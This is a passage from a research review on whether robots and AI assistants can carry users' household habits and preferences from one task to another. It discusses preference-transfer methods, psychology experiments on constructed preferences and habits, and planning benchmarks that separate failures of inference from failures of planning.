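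The policy that took the preference as a number came closer to the requested pressure or tightness than policies that took the request directly as text, when few of the training demonstrations had descriptions. When every style in the training data had a description, the text policies did about as well. The difference was clearer for relative requests. When asked repeatedly to fold "a bit more loosely than before", the policy with the number loosened the fold each time. The text policies soon settled at one tightness, which was much the same whether the request was for looser or tighter folds.

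The number's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer labels and kept track of the last attempt. A single number cannot represent "firmly but slowly", which involves two qualities. The experiments don't show that words can't convey the detail. Robledo and colleagues also used a language model in place of real users and trained a separate policy for each task.

### Moving preferences between tasks

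Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, do try to move preferences from one task to another. Their preferences are comparisons, in which a person watches two short recordings of a robot and says which is better. A *reward model* R learns to score recordings from these judgements, on the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

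A recording that scores one point more than another should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons between the two. Researchers normally collect new comparisons for each task, but PrefO2O uses 100 human comparisons from each of a few source tasks and none from the new one.

The system first turns each of the two recordings into a vector. Robots differ in their joints and sensors, so each task has its own input layer, but all tasks share the rest of the network. The system then subtracts one vector from the other. Both recordings show the same robot doing the same task, so much of what is specific to that task should cancel out, leaving the difference between a better attempt and a worse one.

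A second network compresses this difference into a point in a *latent preference space*, whose dimensions are learned in training and have no names. The point must be enough to reconstruct the difference and to predict which recording the person preferred. Training also pushes the points from each source task towards the same average and spread, so that the tasks overlap.

When the robot practises the new task, it produces pairs of attempts that nobody has judged. PrefO2O matches them to judged pairs from the source tasks by *optimal transport*, a method of matching two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. Its version compares distances within each set, so two pairs match if they lie at similar distances from the other pairs in their own sets.

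PrefO2O then labels each new pair by a weighted vote of its matches. If 70% of the weight comes from pairs in which the person preferred the first attempt, it labels the first attempt as better, with a confidence of 0.7. It multiplies that confidence by a second factor, which shrinks when the network reconstructs the new pair badly, since that suggests the source tasks contained nothing like it. If the reconstruction error equals the average for the source tasks, the factor is about 0.37, and the label gets about 26% of the weight of a fully trusted one.

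Finally, the robot learns the new task by reinforcement learning. Its reward model starts from the one trained on the source tasks and adjusts to the new labels. Unlike Jain and colleagues' system, PrefO2O reuses only the judgements and has to train a new policy for each task.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested PrefO2O on five simulated tasks from MetaWorld, a standard set of jobs for a robot arm, including closing a drawer and opening a door. Each task served in turn as the new one, with three of the other four as sources. PrefO2O did better than earlier transfer methods, including one that received 100 comparisons on the new task itself, and it matched or exceeded policies trained with the simulator's own reward. When the source tasks used a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container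 in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches the recordings without a latent space, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 trials on the same two tasks.

With only one source task, the results depended on which task it was. Some worked almost as well as three together, while others did noticeably worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the "semantic compatibility" of the source and the target. They infer this from the results and have no separate measure of compatibility, so engineers cannot yet use it to choose a source task.

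Their examples suggest what compatibility might consist of. One pair of sweeping attempts differed in how efficiently the arm approached the object, and its closest match was a pair of window-closing attempts. Another pair differed in whether the gripper properly engaged the object, and its closest match came from door opening.

PrefO2O is good evidence that judgements of quality can carry over between related tasks, but weaker evidence about habits. Almost anyone would want the qualities that marked the preferred attempts in the latent space, which were approaching the object, taking a direct path and, to a lesser extent, moving smoothly. The tests also measured task success, and a higher success rate would not help a user who likes the arm to take the long way round the stove. The system learns one set of preferences for everyone and has no input to distinguish between users. A household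 with unusual preferences would presumably have to provide its own 100 comparisons for every source task.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that PrefO2O may not handle preferences about kinds of behaviour that don't appear in any of the source tasks. For example, a robot that had only opened doors and closed drawers might not handle a preference about washing fruit.

### Outside the training data

The main objection to these policies is that they may fail on preferences and tasks unlike those in training. Besides the dishwasher that closed too early, there is direct evidence from Li and colleagues, who tested whether π0.5 could combine and separate preferences given in words. After training on two preferences separately, the policy scored 25% when it had to follow both at once. They also trained it on one preference alone and on that preference together with a second, then asked it to follow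 only the second. It completed 37.5% of the tasks, but its preference score was 0. A planner that works from written rules could separate the two preferences by dropping one sentence. Further training on new tasks can also weaken a policy's response to preferences it already follows.

Supporters of these policies can reply that the training was too narrow. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on data from many robots, homes and tasks, including failed attempts, and gave it labels for how well and how fast each attempt went. In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors. It also did much better when asked to reverse what the robot always did in the training data, which was to put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub.

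That is an improvement on policies that recognise the scene and ignore the instruction, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But someone told π0.7 what to do each time, and the experimenters always asked for the highest quality. The results suggest that broad training makes a policy follow its inputs more closely. Ai and colleagues did not test whether it would also help the policy carry one family's habits from one task to another.

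Users may also find it hard to check what the robot has learned when its policy takes the preference as a vector. If the robot instead writes down "wash fruit at this sink", its owner can see that the rule is tied to one sink and correct it before the family moves house. With a vector, the owner would not notice the mistake until the robot cut unwashed fruit in the new kitchen.

*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets users see the robot's behaviour instead of reading a preference vector. The system separates each demonstration into a task and a style, and represents the style as a point on a line or a map. People label only the extremes, such as the most direct and the most roundabout arm movements. Training places extremes of the same kind at the same point for every task, with intermediate styles in between. A user clicks on a point and watches how the robot would do each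 task in that style. In two user studies, one with a robot arm and one with simulated driving, participants preferred this to the alternatives and found it more consistent, especially after some practice.

A preview is a good way to check a style such as how directly the arm moves, but PECAN can preview only the tasks in its training data. For a new task, the user would have to trust the vector without a preview. The design also assumes that a person wants the same style in every task. Someone who wants the arm to keep its distance while it pours hot coffee, but to take the shortest path with an empty cup, would have to choose a new point each time the robot switched tasks.

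## The case that many habits belong to one task

It is consistent for a user to treat hot coffee and an empty cup differently. If a robot learned from the coffee to keep its distance and then did the same with the cup, it would annoy the user even though it had understood the habit correctly.

The approaches described so far assume that the user's preference exists before the new task begins, so the robot only has to learn it and apply it. On the third view, people partly form their preferences in response to the situation, and many of their habits make sense only in the task where they developed. If so, some of the failures that researchers blame on a robot's learning method occur because the user doesn't want the same thing in the new task.

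### Preferences that people form when asked

Standard economic theory assumes that a person has a settled ranking of the options and will give the same answer to equivalent questions about it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments that contradict this. He concluded that people often construct a preference while answering the question.

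Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair had a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, and a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

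Slovic also describes an experiment on two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick that programme.

A robot that asks about washing fruit could run into the same problem. A user might choose a plan that includes washing over one that is three actions shorter, but say "two" when the robot asks how many extra actions washing is worth. The first answer fits weights of (2, −0.5), and the second is closer to (1, −0.5). The robot could not learn which answer to act on by asking more questions of either kind.

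Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book on this research, also called *The Construction of Preference* (2006). Its preface describes shoppers who prefer a small television to a medium one until the shop adds a large one, when many switch to the medium. A reward function with fixed weights cannot reproduce this, because adding a third television doesn't change the scores of the other two. In a new home, an extra shelf could change which of two familiar places the user prefers for the fruit.

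This idea applies less clearly to routine chores such as washing an apple, because Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Economists also eliminated the inconsistent choices between bets in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Daily chores involve plenty of repetition, so established habits are probably steadier than choices between bets. Preferences are likely to be less stable when a robot asks hypothetical questions or when the user faces a task for the first time.

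### Habits that depend on their surroundings

Established habits can also fail to carry over because they depend on familiar surroundings. Psychologists usually reserve the word "habit" for behaviour that such surroundings trigger automatically, with little guidance from what the person currently intends. *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) followed 115 students who were transferring to a new university. A month before and a month after the move, the students reported how often and in what circumstances they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television.

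Students' habits survived only when relevant parts of the setting stayed the same. For example, a student who used to read the newspaper with other people kept the habit if they still had company. When the setting changed, students dropped some strong habits and did what they now intended to do. Students without strong habits followed their intentions whether or not the setting changed.

Experiments on rats can distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with an injection that causes sickness. A rat that now presses less was pressing to get the pellets, while one that presses as much as before was acting out of habit. Bouton reports that habits depend more on the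 animal's surroundings than goal-directed actions do.

Two people could give a robot identical demonstrations for different reasons. One washes fruit to get it clean, and the other does it automatically because the sink is next to the chopping board. In a new kitchen, the first person would keep washing fruit, but the second might stop.

That doesn't show that the second person has stopped wanting clean fruit. They might be glad if the robot washed it. Wood and colleagues measured what students did, but a household robot has to provide what people want, which may be different. Their results apply most directly to robots that must predict the user's own actions, such as one that fetches the next part while a person builds something.

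### From a practice assembly to a model aeroplane

Nemlekar and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 2021 with 19 graduate students. Each student did a 6-step practice assembly, which took just under four minutes on average, and a 17-step assembly of a model aeroplane, which took about nine minutes. Before each task, they tried out the actions and rated the physical and mental effort each one took. They then planned their preferred order and carried it out. They did not know that the researchers would use one task to predict the other.

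The researchers described each order of work by six features and used linear weights on them, as in the fruit example. Two features recorded whether an action used the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The other four recorded whether physical or mental effort came early or late. If ψ is the share of the task already completed, an action with effort e adds (1 − ψ)e to the early total and ψe to the late total. For example, an action with a physical effort of 4, done a quarter of the way through the task, adds 3 to the early physical total and 1 to the late one. A large weight on late physical effort describes someone who leaves the heavy work until the end.

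Inverse reinforcement learning found weights on six features that explained each student's practice assembly. The same weights then predicted the student's next action at each step of the aeroplane assembly with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for random weights on the same features and 54.3% for picking at random from the available actions.

The student's own weights therefore added 3.8 percentage points, or about two more correct predictions over three complete aeroplanes. Of the 32.3-point improvement over random actions, 28.5 points required no information about the student. Even the 3.8 points may partly reflect preferences that most people share, such as finishing one part before starting another. A stricter test would have compared each student's own weights with another student's.

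Knowing the person helped more at the start, when there were more actions to choose from, than the average suggests. Three actions were possible at the first step, so both kinds of random prediction were right a third of the time, while predictions using the student's own weights were right for 11 of the 19 students. Towards the end, fewer actions remained, which made prediction easier for every method.

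Nemlekar and colleagues describe two students whose preferences did not fully carry over. One liked to keep working on the same part and to leave physically demanding actions until late. In the practice task, this student's last three actions also happened to need more mental effort than the first three, so the robot inferred a preference for leaving mental effort until late. It predicted that the student would begin the aeroplane with the large, physically demanding main wing, because that would let other mentally easy actions come early. The student instead began with a propeller, which took the least physical effort.

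The researchers attribute this to human variability, but they also write that the student's true preference concerned only physical effort. If so, the student had not changed. The student's actions in the practice task fit two explanations, and the robot learned a preference the student never had. Its other predictions for this student were mostly good, with 15 of the 17 actions correct.

The other student did mentally demanding actions first. The robot expected the student to attach the propeller hub at the fifth step, but the student did an easier action and left the hub until the end. Based on the students' written comments, Nemlekar and colleagues suspect that this student was afraid of breaking the propellers during the remaining work. The six features did not include fragility. This case is a better example of the third view, because a concern that arose in the aeroplane task overrode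 a preference the student had shown in practice.

In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (2023), Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 new people and a robot that fetched the parts. This robot could also revise its weights during the aeroplane task. After a wrong prediction, it fitted new weights to the actions the person had taken so far and the actions it expected for the rest of the task.

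| Starting weights | Revised during the task? | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the practice task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the practice task | No | 76.9% |

Starting from the practice weights added 2.6 points, and revising them added 4.9. A robot that knew nothing about the person but learned during the job did slightly better than one that relied entirely on the practice task, although the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The predictions cut people's waiting time by about nine seconds in a job of nearly ten minutes, and 14 of the 18 people preferred this robot to one that waited for orders.

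In simulation, the same researchers gave 20 artificial users either the same preference in both tasks or roughly opposite ones. When the preference stayed the same, the practice weights raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. When it was reversed, a robot that kept the practice weights was right 62% of the time, while one that revised them was right 69% of the time, about as good as starting from random weights. A robot can therefore use an old habit as a first guess at little risk if it keeps watching and the user corrects it. This suits an assembly job, where the person does the work and every action shows the robot whether its guess was right, but a household robot working alone gets far fewer corrections.

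Stefanos Nikolaidis, who worked on both studies, said in USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023) that he expected similar results in other applications, and mentioned cooking, rearranging furniture and house repairs. The studies tested only whether preferences transfer between two assembly jobs, which are the same kind of task. People also did both jobs on the same day or close to it, with the same kinds of tools.

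### Personalising the search for some objects

Even if many habits don't carry over, a robot needs a rule for when to use what it knows about a person. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proposes one for finding mislaid objects. Most people keep a toothbrush in the bathroom, so knowing about the owner adds little, but a phone could be almost anywhere.

They asked 200 adults to complete a short personality questionnaire and to report where they kept 15 common objects. Participants also rated how fixed each object's place was, from 1 for random to 5 for fixed. The average rating is the object's *rigidity*, ρ. The system, called PerSim, makes two estimates of which room an object is in. One uses only how people in general behave, and the other also uses the resident's personality scores. PerSim mixes them as follows:

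p(room) = α × p(room, given personality) + (1 − α) × p(room, for people in general)

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to the range from 0 to 1

PerSim does not personalise its estimate for an object rated 4.3 or higher, and it uses only the personal estimate for one rated 3.8 or lower. At 4.05 it weights the general and personal estimates equally, so if people in general keep the object in the kitchen 60% of the time and the personal estimate is 20%, PerSim uses 40%. Li, Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds at natural gaps in the ratings before they looked at any results.

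Collecting months of data from real homes would have been invasive, so the researchers trained a language model on the survey answers and used it to generate nearly 28,000 object movements. These covered 16 personality profiles in five simulated homes over 14 days. The table compares how often each estimate's top-ranked room was correct. It also gives the change in search cost when PerSim replaced the general estimate. Search cost is the number of rooms visited plus a penalty for checking near the wrong objects in the right room.

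| Objects | General estimate | Personal estimate | Search cost with PerSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, such as a toothbrush | 78.4% | 78.0% | −3.7% |
| Moderate, such as a mug | 52.1% | 54.3% | −6.4% |
| Variable, such as a phone | 47.8% | 61.0% | −12.0% |

Using personality improved the room estimate by 13 points for variable objects but made no useful difference for fixed ones. The mixing rule itself added little, cutting the search cost by 7.8% overall, compared with 7.3% from using the personal estimate for every object. A language model given the simulated residents' personality scores also determined how they moved objects, so the 13-point gain partly reflects how strongly that model linked personality to behavior.

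The 200 human participants were less impressed by the personal predictions. When they compared personal and general predictions without knowing which was which, they preferred the personal one 28.4% of the time for fixed objects and 36.3% of the time for variable ones, excluding ties. Personal predictions did better for variable objects, as expected, but participants still usually preferred the general ones. Li, Wang and colleagues reply that they claim only that the benefit grows as objects become less fixed.

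PerSim doesn't carry a habit from one task to another, and it uses a personality score, which is a crude substitute for watching what someone does. It has only limited relevance to the third view, but it suggests that a robot should decide separately for each habit whether information about the user improves on a guess based on what most people would want.

### Habits applied where they do not belong

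A robot that applied every habit to every task would make the opposite error, acting on a user's preference in tasks where the user doesn't hold it. Someone who rinses fresh berries probably doesn't want the robot to rinse frozen ones for a smoothie. Researchers have studied this error mainly in text assistants that remember facts about their users.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) includes a user who will only see original artists in concert, not tribute acts. When the user later has to choose a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, the assistant mistakenly cites the concert rule to recommend the original branch. Another user has severe social anxiety, needs private one-to-one sessions, and once mentioned preferring female practitioners "if possible". An assistant would be wrong to treat that mild preference as the main criterion in an urgent search for a dermatologist.

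Accurate memories can still lead to bad results. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that accurate memories from ordinary use often influenced an assistant's answers to unrelated requests. This happens partly because assistants look for memories that resemble the request, and a memory can be similar in meaning without being appropriate. For example, a memory about fresh berries may not apply to frozen ones. The memories also changed the assistants' tool calls, the commands they send to other software, which is the result closest to a robot doing the wrong thing.

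*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an assistant that found suitable resources on Indian classical music but still connected them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. It recommends that assistants check where a memory applies before using it, because better recall alone does not fix the problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants show this restraint, for instance by asking general questions that need no personalisation and checking whether the assistant brings up the user's tastes anyway.

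*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts stored preferences by how they should affect a given request. An assistant should ignore a liking for blue when it recommends books. A liking for spicy food can improve a restaurant recommendation, but the assistant doesn't have to use it. It must not recommend steak to a vegetarian. This last kind of preference is a problem for a strong version of the third view, because vegetarianism, like an allergy, applies to every meal the robot cooks, in any kitchen. A robot that treated all preferences as specific to one task would have to relearn these each time, and its mistakes would have much worse consequences than an unwanted rinse.

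### Missing features or changed preferences

Supporters of explicit preferences can reply that a habit may look specific to one task only because the robot described it with the wrong features. The student who left the propeller hub until the end may have preferred to attach fragile parts last in any assembly. Likewise, the single rule "keep your distance when carrying something hot" accounts for different behavior with the coffee and the empty cup.

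The 2023 assembly study offers some support. In a follow-up with 10 new people, Nemlekar and colleagues removed "keep the same part" from the robot's features. When a person took an action more than three steps earlier or later than the robot had predicted, one version of the robot listed features it might be missing and asked whether any mattered. That version predicted 84% of actions correctly, compared with 71% for a version that only revised its existing weights. The 13-point difference is much larger than the gain from starting with a person's own weights in either study.

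However, the researchers had removed a feature they already knew was important and put it on the list for people to find. A household robot's designers would have to think of "frozen" or "fragile" in advance. They could not include every possible feature, because in simulation a robot that added features after every error did worse than one that added them only after large errors. In the main study, 7 of the 18 people said they had considered how much space the parts took up, which was not one of the original features. For 4 of them, it changed the order of work enough to trigger a question.

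The claim that the right features restore transfer is testable only if researchers choose the features before they see the new task. With enough features, any behaviour can be described as a general preference. For example, a robot could give "this is a smoothie" its own negative weight. That would account perfectly for a user who doesn't wash fruit for smoothies, but it would predict nothing about packed lunches.

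A poor practice task is another possible cause. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) call two sets of weights *behaviourally equivalent* in a task if they lead to the same behaviour there. For each possible user, they find all the sets of weights equivalent to the user's in the practice task, then calculate what share of them are also equivalent in the real task. The practice task's score is the average of these shares across users. The fruit example scores badly for a user with weights of (2, −0.5), because (1, −0.5) leads to the same behaviour in the first kitchen but not in the second.

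When 19 people built the aeroplane, the robot's predictions were 81% correct after a practice task that scored 0.47 and 75% correct after one that scored 0.15. In the lower-scoring task, every action that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot could not tell whether a person cared about keeping the same tool or the same part. Some apparent changes of preference are therefore failures to measure the preference. But in an online game with 22 people, the researchers noticed that players often changed their preferences between tasks. Predictions in the game were only 42% correct, even after the better practice task.

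An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people do the practice task and then build the aeroplane twice, with the features fixed in advance. The researchers would learn one set of weights from the practice task and another from the first aeroplane, then use each set to predict how people built the second. If people closely repeated their order but neither set predicted it well, the features would be missing something. If people did not repeat their order, much of the error would be inconsistency that no method could remove. If the aeroplane weights worked well and the practice weights did not, either the preference had changed or the practice task had failed to reveal it. The second possibility would be unlikely with a high-scoring practice task.

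To study a household robot, the researchers would also have to ask users whether they wanted the old habit in the new task. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake a user who had only stopped washing fruit for one who no longer cared whether it was clean.

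## Does the failure lie in inferring the habit or in acting on it?

Even when the user wants the old habit in the new setting, a robot may infer the wrong preference, or infer the right one but plan badly from it. Better vision, more demonstrations or a well-chosen question to the user would help with the first problem, but would do little for a robot that has inferred the habit correctly and still leaves it out of the plan.

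Researchers can test whether a robot fails at inferring a habit or at acting on it by giving the planner the correct preference and measuring how much its plans improve. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, around this comparison. They posted the paper in 2025, then revised it with newer models and published it as *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

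### Planning with and without the right answer

The benchmark has 290 preferences at three levels. The 75 at the lowest level govern details of a single action, such as how full to fill a cup. Another 135 are mostly rules about placement, such as whether fruit belongs on the table or in the fridge. The remaining 80 are rules about ordering, such as cleaning up after cooking. The main results cover only the last two levels.

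Xu and colleagues used a rule-based program instead of people to perform the demonstrations. For each recording, they picked a preference at random, assigned it to one of 50 simulated scenes with suitable objects, and had the program carry out the chore. The 15,000 recordings last one to five minutes each and supply 5,000 test cases.

In each case, the model typically receives three unlabelled recordings, an instruction and the scene it has to work in. Some recordings show the relevant preference with different objects or in different surroundings, and others may show unrelated behaviour, so the model has to find the habits and decide which one matters for the current job. This is easier in one respect than working in a real home, because a scripted user never forgets or makes an exception.

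Xu and colleagues compare three ways of producing a plan. In *end-to-end planning*, the model gets the recordings, the instruction, the scene and a list of possible actions, and writes the plan directly. In *two-stage planning*, it first writes a statement of the user's preference, then plans from that statement under a new prompt that omits the recordings. The third condition uses the same planning prompt but supplies the true preference, so any remaining error comes from the planning.

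They score the plans by edit distance. A plan loses nothing for handling interchangeable objects in a different order, unless the preference itself concerns order. Correct plans average 15.80 actions for placement rules and 35.87 for ordering rules, and those are also the distances that an empty plan would get. The table shows three models that Xu and colleagues tested, two of which they have since replaced with newer ones:

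| Model | Input | Rules | End-to-end | Two-stage | True preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | Placement | 7.41 | 2.18 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | Ordering | 26.00 | 12.61 | 10.17 |
| GPT-4V | Video | Placement | 15.63 | 8.37 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4V | Video | Ordering | 33.75 | 27.52 | 11.36 |
| Llama3 | Text | Placement | 14.74 | 9.67 | 8.22 |
| Llama3 | Text | Ordering | 31.79 | 25.46 | 19.02 |

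Once GPT-5.2 had the true placement rule, its plans were almost perfect, so nearly all its error on those jobs came from planning without the right rule. With ordering rules, a plan of 36 actions still needed about ten edits even when the model was told exactly what the user wanted, so producing long plans is a separate problem.

GPT-4V and Llama3 had almost the same total error, but GPT-4V's main weakness was inference and Llama3's was planning. Averaged over both kinds of rule, their two-stage distances were 17.94 and 17.56. GPT-4V named the right preference in only 43% of cases, but it planned fairly well when it had the true one, with an average distance of 6.31. Llama3 named the right preference in 70% of cases, yet its average distance was still 13.62 when it had the true one. Bad planning is therefore a plausible reason why Llama3 put the pencil on the bed, although we couldn't tell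 that from the plan alone.

### What happens when the model states the preference

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest video-based model in the revised benchmark. Its average distance was 16.62 edits end-to-end, 8.43 in two stages and 5.20 with the true preference. Giving it the true preference therefore removed 11.42 edits. Having it state its own inferred preference, which was often wrong, removed 8.19, or about 72% as many. (A table in the appendix gives a slightly lower two-stage distance, which would raise the share to 74%.) The same calculation gives 81% for GPT-5.2, 59% for Llama3 and 37% for GPT-4V.

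Xu and colleagues argue that because the planner stays the same throughout, the improvement must come from acquiring the preference. This is too quick. Gemini's 16.62 edits have three parts:

| Part of the error | Edits | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disappears when the model states its own inference | 8.19 | 49% |
| Disappears when the true preference replaces that inference | 3.23 | 19% |
| Remains with the true preference | 5.20 | 31% |

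The 5.20 edits are planning errors, and the 3.23 edits come from inferring the wrong preference. The largest part, 8.19 edits, is harder to assign. Gemini removed those edits using the same recordings it had when it planned end-to-end, so it could make the inference. When it went straight to the plan, it either did not make the inference or made it and then did not use it.

A comparison with GPT-5.2 supports this reading. GPT-5.2, working from text, identified the right preference in 82% of cases, while Gemini, working from video, did so in 58%. Yet GPT-5.2 planned slightly worse than Gemini end-to-end, with a distance of 16.70. It should have planned much better if models automatically used the preferences they could name. GPT-5.2 did better only when both models had to state the preference, with a distance of 7.40 to Gemini's 8.43.

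In one example from Xu and colleagues, Gemini received recordings of a user washing fruit before cutting it. When it planned end-to-end, it often skipped the washing and went straight to cutting. It was much more likely to include a stop at the sink when it first had to write down a rule, such as that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

That rule describes the user's movements but not the goal of having clean fruit. A robot following it would also go to the sink before slicing a loaf of bread. But because the rule is in writing, a person could spot the flaw.

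### What else differs between the prompts

The two-stage procedure changes several things at once, most obviously by telling the model that there is a preference to look for. The end-to-end prompt asks for a plan "based on the observed user behavior" and never mentions preferences.

To measure the effect of that reminder, Xu and colleagues added a condition in which the model still wrote its plan directly from the recordings, but the prompt told it to work out the user's preference first, without writing it down. These are the distances, with the two-stage figures from the same test:

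| Model | Rules | Plain end-to-end | With the reminder | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Placement | 8.72 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordering | 24.51 | 15.73 | 12.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | 16.62 | 10.14 | 8.19 |
| Llama3 | Placement | 14.74 | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| Llama3 | Ordering | 31.79 | 28.13 | 25.46 |
| Llama3 | Both | 23.26 | 18.68 | 17.56 |

The reminder alone gave Gemini about three quarters of its gain from two-stage planning (6.48 of 8.43 edits). For placement rules, it gave nearly all of the gain, and Llama3 did slightly better with the reminder than with a written statement. Xu and colleagues accept that thinking about the preference matters more than writing it down.

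Writing the preference down did help with ordering rules, by 3.63 edits for Gemini and 2.67 for Llama3. This makes sense, since a model that must follow a rule through 36 actions has more chances to forget it. The reminder condition may also understate the value of writing, because Gemini 3.1 Pro produces reasoning text before it answers and may have written the preference there.

The prompts also differ in that only the first prompt in two-stage planning includes the list of possible preferences. The list shows the model what kinds of habit to look for, and any preference the model picks from it is already in the benchmark designers' wording. This difference would matter more in a real home, because no family will give its robot a list of all the habits the family might have.

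A robot without the list would have to come up with the preference itself, which seems to be much harder. In Wang, Chin and colleagues' fridge experiments, the language model that did this without asking questions was right only 35% of the time, although the tests differ in too many ways to compare directly.

It is less clear how much the list contributed to the better plans. Xu and colleagues do not mention the list when they describe the reminder condition. If the reminder prompt left it out, Gemini got most of its improvement without the list, and the list can account for little more than the last 1.95 edits. If the prompt included it, either the reminder or the list could be responsible for that improvement.

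Two-stage planning also removes the recordings before the model starts to plan. Gemini received about one image per second of video, so three recordings amount to roughly 180 to 900 images, mostly of rooms and objects irrelevant to the new job. A model might plan better without them even if it had learned nothing about the user. The condition with the true preference has the same advantage, so knowing the preference may not account for all 11.42 edits either.

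Researchers could settle these questions with fairly little work. They could add the list of preferences to the end-to-end prompt, or remove it from the two-stage prompt, and see how much the gap shrinks. They could also give the model both the true preference and the recordings. If its plans were worse than with the true preference alone, the recordings would be interfering with its planning.

### How much the model learns from the demonstrations

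Part of the failure happens before any planning, when the model infers the user's preference. Gemini named the right preference in 57.7% of cases, the best result among models given video. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that received the recordings as lists of actions, scored 85.3%. Two other text models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Opus 4.7, came within two points. Stronger models have been released since, so the best scores today are probably higher.

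Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of input rather than the strength of the model. Llama3 is good evidence for this because it is small and fairly old, yet scored 70.1% from text, well above Gemini. Some of the video models also processed very little of the video. LLaVA-NeXT, which scored 30.9%, used 32 images from each recording. In a five-minute recording, that is about one image every nine seconds, so a quick rinse could easily fall between two of them.

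But no model in the comparison worked from both kinds of input, and a further test suggests that the gap partly reflects something else. Xu and colleagues withheld the recordings and asked the models to name the preference from the instruction and the scene alone:

| Model | Rules | No recordings | With recordings | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | Placement | 31.9% | 63.3% | 31.4 |
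| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | Ordering | 14.3% | 52.1% | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (text) | Placement | 82.0% | 92.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (text) | Ordering | 18.7% | 78.0% | 59.3 |

GPT-5.5 picked the right placement rule 92.5% of the time with recordings of the user and 82% of the time without them, so its placement score is a poor measure of how well it learns a person's habits. Ordering rules are a much better test. GPT-5.5 got only 19% of them right without recordings, so almost everything above that had to come from the user's behaviour.

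Xu and colleagues attribute the 82% to common sense about where things usually go. Common sense probably explains part of the score, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it. Suppose the list contains "fruit on the table" and "fruit in the fridge", and the benchmark assigns each to half of its users. A model that always follows convention will be right half the time. To score 82%, it would need either a large majority of users with conventional habits, or an instruction and scene that narrow the choice.

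Gemini's result suggests that the scene does narrow the list. As a leading model, Gemini presumably has as much common sense about fruit as GPT-5.5, yet it got only 32% of placement rules right without recordings. GPT-5.5 received the scene as text, which may have included the names of the relevant objects and so made the right entry on the list easier to pick.

The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of how much harder it is to infer habits from video than from text. Averaged over both kinds of rule, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 27.6 points with the recordings, but it already led by 27.3 points without them. Both models gained about 35 points from the user's behaviour. The fairest comparison is on ordering rules, where the two models started from similar scores. GPT-5.5 gained 59 points there from reading the recordings, while Gemini gained 38 from watching them, which suggests that video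 does make habits harder to infer.

Giving the models more demonstrations generally improved both the inference and the plans, but the gains shrank as the number rose from one to five. EILEV, a video model designed for first-person recordings, sometimes did worse with five demonstrations than with three. More demonstrations alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap.

### Robots that have already been told

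If the main obstacle were inferring the habit, a robot that had been told about it should have little trouble applying it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MEMENTO, in which a language model controls a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in 12 scenes. The model only chooses what to do next. The simulator handles perception and movement perfectly, so the robot cannot fail because it fails to see a cup or drops it.

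Each job comes up twice. The first time, the user explains it in full. For example, the user asks the robot to take a cup and a dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and adds that this is "my dinner setup". The robot stores the instruction along with its reasoning, actions and observations. Later, in the same scene, the user asks only for the dinner setup. The goal is the same, so any drop in the success rate shows how badly the model uses the stored record.

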